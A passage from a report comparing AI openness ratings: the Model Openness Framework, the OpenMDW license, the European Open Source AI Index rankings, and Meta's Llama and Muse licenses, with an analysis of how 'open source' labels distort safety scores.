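None of the framework's authors replied in that thread, but another participant answered that OSI had borrowed only the list and would apply its own legal standards. In a later thread, *Moving the Checklist to v1.0, MOF and Mozilla' Framework*, a participant drafting OSI's checklist conceded that the framework reflected the needs of the Linux Foundation's generative AI group and did not suit all machine learning. White and colleagues also acknowledge in their paper that the framework suits deep learning but does not carry over completely to reinforcement learning.

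The complaint about intellectual property law seems justified for weights. White and colleagues called software licenses incompatible with weights, but LF AI & Data accepted those licenses for weights in the specification two months after the paper's October 2024 version. The complaint about existing practice is less serious, since they wanted to change how developers release models. It would become more serious if few developers ever used the classes.

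A participant in another thread, *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition is available for comments*, criticized Class III as far too low a standard. They called a Class III release "basically the Llama model" and thought it barely useful even for running the model, since people would have to trust the developer and work out the inference code themselves. White and colleagues write that Class III has everything a person needs to study and modify a model, but also that it lacks what they would need to analyze the training data. The critic took this for a mistake. The comparison with Llama is fair for the components, but Llama's license restricts use, so Llama would fail the openness test.

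The same critic compared Class II to "ToxicCandy", a term for models that look free but depend on data nobody else can get. The critic considered only Class I close to real open source. A "Class 0" could go above it for releases whose datasets also have open licenses, which would separate data that people may reuse from data they may only look at. Few large language models would probably qualify for it.

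### OpenMDW: one license for the whole release

A developer who follows the framework's advice may need separate licenses for a release's code, its documents, and its data and weights. The Linux Foundation wrote the Open Model, Data & Weights License Agreement, or OpenMDW, to replace these with a single license. *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (Linux Foundation, 2025) lists Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft among the collaborators on the license. *Simplifying AI Model Licensing with OpenMDW* (Caldeira, 2025) presents it as a simpler way to meet the framework's goal of openness across all components.

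Version 1.1 of the license came out on May 28, 2026. It lets people use, copy, modify and distribute the materials royalty-free, including for commercial purposes, and covers the provider's copyrights, patents, database rights and trade secrets in them. Anyone who passes the materials on must keep the license and notices but doesn't have to publish their own changes. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Nvidia will use the license for future releases in its Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron model families. Dolan (2026) submitted the license to OSI that August in *For Approval*, and the foundation later set up a public list of models that use it.

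OpenMDW covers only the files the developer chooses to release. In a message that Sado (2026) answered on OSI's mailing list (*For Approval*), Mike Dolan of the Linux Foundation gave the example of a Class II release that includes inference code and evaluation data but omits the research paper and the preprocessing code. A company could also release only its weights under OpenMDW. Recipients would have every right they need in those weights, but the release would be too incomplete even for Class III. A rater who sees "OpenMDW" on a model therefore learns what rights recipients have, but still has to check which components were released.

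The license also does not promise that the provider holds every right in the materials. Recipients are "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights, such as those of authors whose text is in a dataset. Chestek (2026), in *For Approval*, feared that a business could lose its license for failing at this "impossible task". Dolan replied that "solely responsible" only assigns the risk and creates no duty. Sado agreed that this was the more natural reading but proposed adding a sentence to settle the matter.

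Reviewers also disagreed about how the license treats lawsuits. Under version 1.0, people who sued over patents in the materials could lose their license. Version 1.1 extends this to copyright suits but exempts people who sue in response to someone else's claim. One participant feared that the wording might affect witnesses and jurors (Fontana, 2026, *For Approval*).

OSI's decision affects the framework because version 1.0 of the specification requires an OSI-approved license for all code, including the architecture code in Class III. Under a strict reading, a developer who released everything under OpenMDW before OSI approved it would not qualify for any class. But the specification elsewhere allows "some flexibility" for equivalent licenses, and LF AI & Data would presumably extend that to OpenMDW, its parent organization's license.

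### What a class says about safety

LF AI & Data excludes AI safety from the framework's scope, along with bias, fairness, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), security and privacy. None of the 17 components is a dedicated safety document. The closest is the model card, which the specification requires. It recommends that the card cover risks and what the developer did to reduce them, but a release without that information can still qualify for its class.

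Developers must also publish evaluation results, which may include tests for toxicity, bias or truthfulness. The specification lets developers choose the tests, so mathematics and coding scores would be enough. It does not require testing whether the model helps with cyberattacks or weapons.

The higher classes give outsiders more to examine. Class II requires the code for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the stages in which developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests. Class I adds the data for those stages. Researchers could use the code and data to find out why a model's refusals fail, but others could use them to train a version that refuses nothing. White and colleagues list outside audits as a benefit of openness and loss of control over a released model as a risk.

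A safety rater could reasonably treat Class I as evidence that an audit is possible, but would need to check separately whether one has been done. A developer who tested a model for months and described its dangers in detail gets the same Class I badge as one who published only coding scores and a model card with no mention of risk.

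## The European Open Source AI Index: graded evidence on each component

In the European Open Source AI Index, each component a developer releases adds to the total score, even if others are missing, and outsiders can do the grading. Under the Model Openness Framework, by contrast, a release without a data card gets no class, however much else the developer published, and the developer usually fills in the form. Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, who study language and technology at Radboud University in the Netherlands, founded the index and maintain it with a small team of academics and community members.

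Dingemanse and Liesenfeld launched the European Open Source AI Index in July 2023 as "Opening Up ChatGPT", the Radboud project that the Columbia Convening's framework listed among the scores. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) call it the first global openness index for instruction-tuned language models, which are models trained further to follow requests. It soon covered more than 50 models. In February 2025 they introduced it under its present name, with guides, search filters, and coverage of text, image, code, video and audio models.

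### Fourteen dimensions and three grades

*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) divides openness into 14 dimensions and grades each one open, partial or closed. The table lists the evidence needed for the top grade in 2024 and what has happened to each dimension since.

| Dimension | Evidence for "open" in 2024 | Current index |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | All code for processing data and training the model | Kept |
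| Base model data | All pretraining datasets open to inspection | Kept |
| Base model weights | Weights shared, and training procedure open to inspection | Kept, but sharing the weights is enough |
| Instruction-tuning data | All datasets from the later training stages open to inspection | Kept |
| Instruction-tuned weights | Final weights fully open to inspection | Kept |
| Code documentation | Comprehensive, for every component | Kept |
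| Architecture | Full account of the system's design, hardware and training setup | Kept as "hardware architecture" |
| Preprint | Archived papers, not necessarily peer-reviewed, covering all parts of the system | Kept |
| Paper | Peer-reviewed papers covering all parts, including data | Kept |
| Model card | Comprehensive account of design, training and evaluation | Kept |
| Datasheet | Comprehensive account of how the developer collected and curated the data | Kept |
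| Package | A packaged release in a public software repository | Dropped |
| API | Unrestricted access for other people's programs | Dropped |
| License | OSI-approved or RAIL licenses covering the whole system | Kept, but only OSI-approved licenses count |

Usually, a partial grade means that the developer released or documented some of the material, and a closed grade means that it released or documented none. A paid or restricted API counted as partial. An open grade is worth 1 point, a partial grade 0.5 and a closed grade 0. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse weighted every dimension equally and sorted the models by total points.

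Anyone can propose a grade, but the proposal must link to evidence, such as the developer's documentation, a paper or the source code. A reviewer who knows the field checks the grade before publication. In 2024 the reviewers used only what the developer had published. The index still works in much the same way, and its *Contribution Guidelines* ask contributors to give links and reasons for every grade. This is slower than having the developer fill in a form, but it lets readers check the evidence for a grade they doubt.

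The maintainers had dropped the package and API criteria by April 2026, leaving 12. They have also added three performance classes (limited, full and latest) so that people can compare the openness of models with roughly similar abilities.

Under the changed license criterion, a developer can now lose part of a point for restricting harmful uses with a RAIL license. Only OSI-approved licenses count under the definitions in Ecosyste.ms' *main-database*, a copy of the index's instructions. In 2024, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse thought RAIL licenses might be more suitable than standard open licenses for any system above the lowest risk category.

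None of the 14 dimensions for text models measures safety. For image generators, which usually have no instruction-tuning stage, the 2024 paper replaced the two instruction-tuning dimensions with watermarking and prompt moderation, the filtering of users' requests. Both measure only disclosure, so a developer who fully documented that its images had no watermark got the same grade as one who documented a good watermark. That is reasonable in an openness index, but a safety rater who copied the grade would credit the developer for a safeguard that might not exist.

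### The 2024 survey

For the 2024 paper, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse searched the web for systems whose makers advertised them as open or open source. They graded 40 text generators and 6 image generators, with OpenAI's ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed reference points. They aimed to include systems from both well-known companies and small teams, so the sample describes the market for "open" models at the time rather than all of generative AI.

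The most open text generators were Ai2's OLMo Instruct, BigScience's BLOOMZ and LLM360's AmberChat. Roughly the bottom third of the models offered weights and little else, and some were barely more open than ChatGPT. Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral all ranked low. Meta had introduced Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source large language model", and Mistral's website claimed "the best open source models".

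Training data was the weakest area. Developers rarely shared or disclosed datasets for pretraining or fine-tuning, and most models in the lower half came with only a generic description of their data. Peer-reviewed papers were also rare. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe "release by blogpost", in which a company announces a model with a table of benchmark scores but doesn't publish a paper that would let others check them.

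A comparison of BLOOMZ and Llama 2 shows how the grading works. BigScience published the code for training, fine-tuning and running BLOOMZ, while Meta published only scripts for running Llama 2. BigScience documented its training data in detail. Meta described its own only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". It also used more than one million human comparisons in fine-tuning but did not release them. Both developers shared weights, though Meta required people to request access. A rater who looked only at the weights would have found the releases fairly similar.

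Among the image generators, Stable Diffusion was clearly the most open. Outside researchers had been able to examine its datasets and found legal problems, pornography and misogynistic content in them.

### Standings in August 2026

The European Open Source AI Index ranked 123 text entries in its latest update, on August 27, 2026. YuLan-Mini, from China's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, is first, followed by Apertus, from Switzerland, and then BLOOMZ and OLMo 3.

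| Position | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | YuLan-Mini | Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence |
| 2 | Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative |
| 3 | BLOOMZ | BigScience |
| 4 | OLMo 3 | Ai2 |
| 5 | SmolLM3 | Hugging Face |
| 31 | BERT | Google |
| 61 | gpt-oss | OpenAI |
| 86 | Llama 4 | Meta |
| 96 | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral |
| 121 | Command A | Cohere |
| 122 | Grok 2 | xAI |
| 123 | Lumo | Proton |

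Small differences in rank mean little. If the maintainers still use the 2024 point values, 12 criteria allow only 25 totals, from 0 to 12 in half-point steps, so many of the 123 entries must be tied. OLMo's fall from first in the summer of 2025 to fourth doesn't show that Ai2 became less open. OLMo's April 2026 entry linked to training data, code, weights, papers and datasheets, with no obvious gap.

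The index's ranking also differs from OSI's verdicts. BLOOMZ is third, although BLOOM, the model behind it, fails OSI's definition because of its license. Because the score is additive, BigScience's data, code and papers easily make up for the license. LLM360's Crystal is 111th, although OSI's volunteers passed CrystalCoder from the same developer. The two reviews may have covered different versions, but the gap is large enough that a rater should check the evidence before relying on either result.

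Because the index adds up points, a model can also rank far above the model it was built on. OpenChat, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, ranks 26th, while Llama 3 ranks 117th. OpenChat's developers presumably earned their points by publishing their own fine-tuning work, but they couldn't publish Meta's pretraining data. Someone who wanted to know what data OpenChat was pretrained on would therefore learn little more than they would about Llama 3.

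The list has no entry for Mistral Large 4. It includes some models from 2026, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5, but other entries are for older versions. Google's Gemma entry is for Gemma 3, and the Apertus entry is for the September 2025 version, not Apertus 1.5. The maintainers also include only systems whose makers call them open, which leaves out companies that keep everything secret and don't claim to be open. The system in last place therefore has the widest gap between what its maker claims and what it released, but it isn't necessarily the most secretive system in existence.

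### Lumo, Mistral 3 and BERT

Proton, a European company known for private email, released the chatbot Lumo in July 2025. It marketed Lumo's code as "fully open source, so anyone can verify that it's private and secure". Dingemanse (2025) found no training data, weights, architecture or documentation, and called Lumo the least open "open" assistant the index had added.

Proton's Lumo account replied on Bluesky that "Lumo isn't a model; it uses open models", and pointed to its privacy policy, which listed OLMo 2, two Mistral models and OpenHands, a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Dingemanse answered in an update that the only open code he could find was for the mobile and web apps. Proton had not published Lumo's system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the models) or its method for choosing which model answers a question. He left the grades unchanged but acknowledged that Lumo might not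 be enough of a single system to belong in the index.

Proton has a point about the category, since several criteria, such as pretraining data, make little sense for a service that sends questions to other companies' models. But Proton had claimed that people could verify Lumo's privacy, which would require the code that handles their messages on Proton's servers. *Lumo*, a separate review from "is it really FOSS?", also found open licenses on the apps but no source code for the service. The title of a Privacy Guides forum thread, *Proton markets Lumo as "open source"*, attributes to Proton's support staff the explanation that open source was a "long-term intention". If the quotation is accurate, the staff conceded most of Dingemanse's argument.

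Mistral released its Mistral 3 family on December 2, 2025. The announcement, Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*, uses the phrase "open-sourcing our models" and also describes Mistral Large 3 as a "permissive open weight" model. The same day, Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of open-washing by treating the two terms as equivalent. He was particularly annoyed because Mistral had recently signed an OSI letter in support of open data. His post includes no reply from Mistral. A few months earlier, Dingemanse had credited Mistral with retreating from "open source" to the more accurate "open weights".

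The index's entry for *Mistral Large 3* records weights for both the base and the final model under Apache 2.0, but no information about pretraining or fine-tuning data, and no training code, preprint, peer-reviewed paper or datasheet. The model card mostly explains how to run the model. Under the 2024 point values, the model would score about 3 out of 12. The open-washing charge is justified under OSI's definition, since the entry shows neither data information nor training code. Yet The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open source AI model* called it "fully open source under the Apache-2.0 license", so a rater who relied on press coverage would have repeated the error.

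The entry for Mistral Large 3 has two faults. It reports no information on hardware, although Mistral's announcement gives the number and type of processors used in training, which might justify a partial grade. Its model card link also leads to a page for another company's model. Correcting these mistakes would not move the model near the top, and both are easy to find because the evidence is public.

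BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and called open source, is a much older case. Google published the code and weights, and its paper named two sources of training data: English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels that is no longer available. Liesenfeld (2025), in *BERT*, calls the model "the original sin of open-washing" because Google never fully explained what data it used and thousands of researchers built on BERT without asking. He adds that using BookCorpus violated the publisher's terms of service, and that journalists had raised this with Google by 2016. He cites no later clarification from Google.

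This is the weakest of the three accusations. In 2018 people generally judged open source by the license on the code, and there was no accepted definition for models. BERT also did fairly well by the index's own grades, ranking 20th when Liesenfeld published his retrospective, above most models from the following seven years. His complaint makes more sense as an objection to the precedent BERT set, which was to accustom researchers to using a model whose training data they could not inspect.

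### Is a preprint worth as much as a dataset?

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that openness is composite, because a model has many parts, and graded, because each part can be more or less open. They compare it to press freedom, which analysts judge from several kinds of evidence, rather than to temperature, which takes one reading. Adding up the scores for each part loses some of this detail, sorting the totals into bands like the EU's energy labels loses more, and calling a model simply open or closed loses even more. They object most to judging a model by one feature. Almost half the text generators in their 2024 survey would have counted as open if judged by weights alone, but only a handful would have if judged by instruction tuning alone.

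They also expect companies to lobby for whichever feature is easiest to provide. Their example is fair trade coffee, where large companies adopted a standard and then weakened it. The EU AI Act gives them a reason to worry, since it exempts some openly licensed models from documentation duties.

They single out training data and consider its full disclosure the key to meaningful openness, but the equal weights don't obviously reflect this. Releasing the entire pretraining dataset earns 1 point, the same as a preprint. If the developer later publishes the preprint in a peer-reviewed journal, what may be nearly the same text earns 2 points. Documentation accounts for 6 of the current 12 criteria, and the two kinds of training data for only 2.

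A developer can lose more than those 2 points by keeping its data secret. Suppose it discloses nothing about its data but releases and documents everything else. It gets no points for either kind of data or for the datasheet. Six other criteria mention data: training code, code documentation, hardware, the preprint, the paper and the license. A strict reviewer would reduce each of these to partial, leaving the developer with 6 points out of 12.

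Suppose another developer publishes all its data and model weights under open licenses, but no code or documentation. It gets 4 points for the data and weights and perhaps half a point for the license, for a total of 4.5, which is still less than the secretive developer's 6. If each data criterion counted triple, the maximum would be 16, the first developer would still have 6 points, and the second would have 8.5. The ranking therefore depends on how the criteria are weighted, which evidence cannot settle.

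Liesenfeld and Dingemanse chose equal weights for simplicity, but say that someone who needs to know exactly what is in the training data might give that component more weight. Kalra (2025) makes a similar point about professions in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, a guide on the index's website. Musicians, for instance, may care less about code than about whose work a developer used. A general-purpose ranking needs some weights, and equal ones are at least easy to understand and undo. But a rater who needs evidence about data should use the data grades and ignore the total.

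Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, distinguishes four kinds of disclosure: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset. The index accepts any one of them as satisfactory, so its data grades can be misleading. If "satisfactory" means the top grade, a developer who lists its sources in a preprint gets credit for both the preprint and the data without releasing any data, and scores higher than one who publishes only the dataset. Blankvoort warns that the disclosures for an "open-data" model may lack the details a particular person needs. A list of sources may be enough for an author who wants to know whether a developer used their books, but not for someone checking for data poisoning.

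The audits of Stable Diffusion's training data are good evidence that publishing data can expose harms, but publishing also gives the harmful material to anyone who downloads the dataset. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that experts should examine some data in private, especially where it may contain images of child sexual abuse. They reject this as an excuse for general secrecy, and suspect that companies often cite safety to avoid legal trouble. Under the index's criteria, though, a developer who withheld a dataset for a good reason would lose the same points as one hiding copyright violations.

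### A license taxonomy and an index for music

In *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Francisco Eiras and colleagues graded the code and data at each stage of a model's development by how far the license restricts their use. They applied this taxonomy to 40 large language models. The Radboud index mostly measures whether a component is available and has a separate criterion for the license. A company choosing a model for a product would probably learn more from the taxonomy, since a restrictive license on the weights could rule the model out but lowers its index score by at most 1 point out of 12. The index is more useful for finding out how well a developer documented its work.

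MusGO adapts the Radboud method to models that generate music. Roser Batlle-Roca and colleagues asked researchers in music information retrieval, the field that studies music with computers, which kinds of openness mattered to them. Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) report in *MusGO* that the respondents considered code, weights and documentation more essential than an API or a software package. The MusGO team therefore separated "essential" criteria from "desirable" ones. The Radboud maintainers later removed the API and package criteria from their own index, but did not divide the remaining 12 in this way.

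## The Llama licenses: restricted terms under an open source label

Meta has described its Llama models as open source since July 2023, but none of them has had an open license. The license carries little weight in the European Open Source AI Index, but it determines whether some companies may use Llama.

### Terms from Llama 1 to Llama 4

Meta released the first Llama for research only, according to SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide*. Five months later, it released Llama 2 under a license that allowed commercial use with conditions. Meta has since revised the license several times.

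| Version | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Llama 1 (February 2023) | Research only, no commercial use |
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Commercial use allowed, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission; no using outputs to improve other language models; acceptable-use policy |
| Llama 3 (April 2024) | Same threshold, policy and ban on using outputs; products must display "Built with Meta Llama 3" |
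| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Same threshold and policy; developers may train other models on outputs but must put "Llama" at the start of those models' names |
| Llama 3.2 (September 2024) | Same as Llama 3.1, but people and companies in the EU get no rights to multimodal models |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Same as Llama 3.2 |

The rule on outputs changed the most. In the Llama 2 license, Meta forbade people to use the model or its outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama 2 and its derivatives. The evidence that the Llama 3 license kept this ban includes a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Meta dropped the ban from the Llama 3.1 license and relied on the naming rule instead. Under that rule, a small company that trained a chatbot on Llama's answers could publish it, but only with "Llama" in its name.

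The user threshold affects very few companies. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* applies it to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than 700 million users in the calendar month before the version came out. A company that passed 700 million later could keep using that version but would need permission for the next one. A company already above the threshold has no rights until Meta grants them, and Meta may refuse for any reason. The Llama 3 license makes an exception for anyone who receives the model inside a finished product, so a very large company can buy software that contains Llama without asking Meta for permission.

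Meta lists the limit on EU users among the prohibited uses in its *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. The limit covers multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, but people in the EU may still use products that others have built on these models. Europeans could download the text-only versions of Llama 3.2, but all the Llama 4 models that Meta released handle images, so a company based in Paris has no right to use any Llama 4 model directly.

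### The dispute over the label

When Meta announced Llama 2, Mark Zuckerberg said that "open source drives innovation" because it lets many more developers build with new technology. Fortune (2023) contrasted the announcement's altruistic tone with the license's little-noticed 700-million-user clause, which it described as a move to lock out rivals.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) objected within days. Its *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The definition of open source software forbids discrimination against persons or groups, which the user threshold violates, and against fields of endeavor, which the acceptable-use policy violates. EleutherAI, the nonprofit laboratory behind the Pythia models, praised Llama 2's license as Meta's most permissive yet but called the open source claim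 misinformation, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*.

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, acknowledged the limits but defended them in The Verge's *Meta’s AI research head wants open source licensing to change* (2023) as a balance between the benefits of sharing information and the potential costs to Meta's business. She also argued that existing licenses do not suit AI models. Software licenses give users little protection against copyright claims, and a model trained on huge amounts of other people's work exposes users to more such claims. Stefano Maffulli of OSI accepted that OSI-approved licenses might fall short for AI. Meta has since argued that existing definitions of open source do not fit AI either.

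Pineau's point about copyright is a good reason to write a new license, but it doesn't explain the user threshold, because a company with 700 million users faces the same copyright problem as one with 7 million. Meta's reply is more relevant to which components a developer must publish, a question on which critics of OSI's own definition also disagree with one another. The objection to Llama's license is based only on the older rule that a license must treat everyone alike, so it doesn't depend on how that question is answered.

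OSI made a similar argument in 2025, when some critics blamed its new AI definition for the confusion over Llama. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, OSI replied that Meta's open-washing and OSI's response to it had both begun before the definition existed. A participant in the forum thread of the same title also objected to the exclusion of Europeans from Llama 4. Another participant, in *Case-in-Point*, guessed that Zuckerberg might think OSI's definition applies only to source code, and raised the doubt over whether copyright covers weights, which affects Meta's restrictions as much as any open license.

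In 2025 Meta sponsored a Linux Foundation paper on the economic benefits of open source AI, and its website said the findings showed what "open source AI models, like Llama" were achieving. Amanda Brock, head of the industry group OpenUK, complained that neither Meta nor the paper acknowledged that Llama wasn't open source under any definition, according to ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*.

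### Muse Glimmer and other releases of 2026

On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a personal computer. Its license is Apache 2.0, with no user threshold, naming rule or exclusion of Europeans. The programmer Simon Willison, who reviews new models on his blog, called this a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old" (Willison, 2026). Because there is no naming rule, the user arpecious was able to publish a derivative of Muse Glimmer called *Optime 30B*. The license of any recent Llama model would have required the name to start with "Llama".

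In its announcement, Meta wrote of "open sourcing the model weights", as quoted in Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI*. This wording is more accurate than the claims for Llama, because it names the component and the license is open. The release still doesn't meet OSI's definition, under which weights alone cannot be open source. Meta described the training data only in general terms, as a mix of synthetic and organic material in more than 100 languages, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). According to Saini's summary of her remarks in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026), Brock told a reporter that Meta had used "a true open source licence" but had released only the weights.

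Two much larger models from 2026 have restrictive licenses.

| Release | License on the weights | Developer's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, July) | Companies that sell the model as a service need a separate agreement | "Open weight" |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta, August) | Apache 2.0 | "Open sourcing the model weights" |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta, October) | Companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement before selling access | "Open-weight" |

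Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has tightened its terms. Its Kimi K2 license required only that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name (InfoQ, 2025). Kimi K3's license requires a separate agreement for some commercial uses. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and policy, interprets this to mean that internal use is free but anyone who sells the model as a service needs a deal, probably with a share of the revenue. Willison (2026) gives Moonshot credit for consistently calling the model open weight rather than open source.

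Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights. Its license requires companies with more than $20 million in revenue to notify Meta and sign a commercial agreement before they offer the model through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. Far more companies exceed that limit than have 700 million users, but most of them don't sell access to models. A hospital group could use Muse Spark Open internally without asking Meta, while a medium-sized cloud company would need an agreement to resell it. The license also lets developers train smaller models on the model's outputs, which Llama 2's license prohibited.

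Restrictive licenses seem to be growing more common among the largest open-weight models, while developers are becoming less likely to call those models open source. The French company Mistral released Devstral 2 in 2025 under a "modified MIT" license that, as Willison reports, gives no rights to companies above a certain monthly revenue. Duan (2025) had already complained about the growing number of altered open source licenses for models in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a message on OSI's mailing list. These are only a few examples, and DeepSeek, for instance, still uses permissive licenses such as MIT.

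Journalists and distributors are less careful about the wording than developers have become. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, uses "open-weight" in the headline and "open-source" in the opening sentence. Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight downloads, announced the same model as "open source" in *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta's executives also still use "open source" in interviews and posts. Zuckerberg called Meta "a strong supporter of open source" on the day Muse Glimmer came out.

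### Why a company would want the label

Part of the appeal is goodwill, because "open source" makes a release sound more like a gift to the public and less like a business decision than "available under Meta's terms" would. Pineau also hoped that outside developers would improve Meta's models as they had improved PyTorch, the programming tool for machine learning that Meta made open source in 2016. The label leads those developers to expect that they probably won't need legal advice before they start.

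That advantage disappears when developers read the license. Willison (2025) thought Llama's terms were becoming a liability because Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen were good alternatives, and the restrictions were just annoying enough to make developers choose one of those instead. Meta's use of Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer fits this explanation, since the company was trying to win developers back from Chinese rivals. Meta later restricted Muse Spark Open, which suggests that it was willing to give up revenue from a small model but not from a large one.

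Meta may also call Llama open source to gain regulatory relief. Brock warned that open-washing had become a problem for society as a whole because the EU's AI rules grant exceptions based on the term "open source". Zuckerberg has also used the term to argue that the US government must reduce restrictions on training data "if we want American open source models to lead". The EU exceptions are a less convincing motive for Llama in particular. Meta adopted the label a year before the EU AI Act came into force, while it was still being negotiated, and later excluded Europeans from its multimodal models. IO+, a Dutch technology publication, suggests that Meta excluded them to avoid the Act's requirements. If so, Meta didn't expect the label alone to protect it.

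David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah West give a broader explanation in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They find that an open AI system can be transparent and let others reuse and build on it, but that this doesn't give outsiders the data, labor and computing power that a few companies control. They also argue that a company can benefit from openness by setting the standards other developers use. For instance, when researchers build on PyTorch, their work fits easily into Meta's own systems. On this account, even a model with a perfect license could leave power with the same few companies, and companies can use the language of openness to argue against regulation while keeping their advantage.

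Muse Spark Open's weights fit on two high-end Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). Many universities and companies could afford to run it without Meta's help, so the release reduces their dependence on hosted services. But very few could train a comparable model, so they must wait for Meta to decide whether to publish the next one. Meta is already withholding a more advanced model, Muse Wonder. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI unit, gave security and performance as the reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

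### What a false label does to a score

To see how much a false label might matter, suppose a rater grades developers on 14 equally weighted criteria. One covers whether the model has an open license, four cover whether the developer monitors use and acts on misuse after release, and nine cover testing, documentation and governance. A developer publishes weights under a restrictive license and calls them open source. It passes seven of the nine criteria on testing, documentation and governance, but fails the license criterion and all four on monitoring and misuse.

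| How the rater treats the imaginary release | Score |
|---|---|
| Reads the license and excuses nothing | 7 of 14, or 50% |
| Accepts the label as proof of an open license | 8 of 14, or 57% |
| Fails the license, but drops the monitoring criteria because the developer says "open source" | 7 of 10, or 70% |
| Accepts the label and drops the monitoring criteria | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| Makes an open license a gate | 0 |

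With an additive score, failing the license test lowers a developer's score by 1/14 of the total, or about 7 percentage points, which it could recover by passing one more documentation criterion. This understates the problem for a company that the license bars from using the model, since good documentation is of no use to it. A gate, which sets the whole score to zero if the license fails, is too harsh. BLOOM, despite its published data and code, would get the same zero as a release with almost nothing in it, and a developer that had already failed on the license could not raise its score by publishing its data.

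A better fix is to call a release "open source" only if its license qualifies, and to leave the component score unchanged. The hypothetical release would then score 50 percent, with a note that its license restricts use. The drawback is that readers would no longer have a single number for ranking developers, and some would ignore the note.

Exempting a developer from duties because of the label distorts the rating more. It raises the hypothetical release's score from 50 to 70 percent, nearly three times the effect of the license criterion itself. The usual reason is that developers can't monitor how others use weights on their own computers. That is true of any open-weight model, whatever its license, so a rater who accepts this reason should base the exemption on whether the weights can be downloaded, not on the "open source" label. If the exemption is instead meant to reward developers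 for giving something to the public, a developer who uses a restrictive license hasn't earned it. Meta also keeps some control that a developer using Apache 2.0 gives up. It can make the largest companies ask for permission, and it could require them to monitor misuse as a condition.

The rater could instead excuse developers only from duties they cannot perform. A company that also offers its model through its own chatbot would still have to monitor the chatbot. For the downloadable version, it might have to test what happens when someone removes the model's safeguards, and give people a way to report misuse. This approach takes more work because the rater has to investigate each way the developer distributes the model. It also leaves small nonprofit developers with duties that a blanket excuse would remove.

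A rubric that relies on developers' descriptions of themselves can make both mistakes at once. The imaginary release then scores 80 percent, the same as it would with a real open license and the same documentation and testing. Raters can avoid this by reading the license and every policy it incorporates. The Llama 4 limit on EU users, for example, is in the acceptable-use policy, so someone who read only the main text of the license would miss it. Press coverage is a poor substitute. The Verge described Meta's limit as a license fee for developers with more than 700 million daily users, but the license counts monthly users and requires permission rather than a set fee. SoylentNews reposted the article, including the mistake, under the title *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change*.

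Reading licenses takes time and sometimes legal judgment. A rater can check fairly quickly that a file matches the standard Apache 2.0 text, but a "modified MIT" license needs a careful reading because one added sentence can remove every right from some companies. Even then, the meaning may be unclear. Duan asked whether someone who used Kimi K2 only to clean a dataset would have to follow its display rule for a model trained on that data, and how to count monthly users when the license allows sublicensing. A rater who can't settle such questions should mark the license as disputed rather than guess.

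### Use restrictions as a safety measure

A defender of Meta could reasonably reply that parts of the acceptable-use policy prevent harm, so a less open license might deserve more safety credit. Meta forbids people from using Llama 4 to generate fake reviews or connecting it to tools designed for unlawful activity. It also requires anyone who builds a product on the model to tell users about known dangers. These rules would probably prevent some harm if companies obeyed them.

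The other terms have little to do with safety. The user threshold could in theory help Meta supervise the products that reach the most people, but the clause sets no safety condition and lets Meta refuse a rival for commercial reasons. Llama 2's ban on using its outputs to train other models protected Meta from competitors. The naming rule might help investigators trace a harmful model back to Llama, but anyone who wanted to hide the model's origin could ignore the rule. The EU limit depends on where a person lives or a company is based, regardless of how they plan to use the model.

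Meta would find even the safety terms hard to enforce, for the same reasons that weaken behavioral-use licenses in general. It does ask people for contact information before they download Llama 2, and in the Llama 4 policy it asks the public to report violations. These steps might make enforcement a little easier.

The policy also covers uses that Meta may have done little to test. In answers to developers' questions, Meta lets them adapt Llama 4 to languages beyond the 12 it supports if they follow the license and policy. The license makes developers responsible for safe use in those languages, but that isn't evidence that the model's safeguards work in them.

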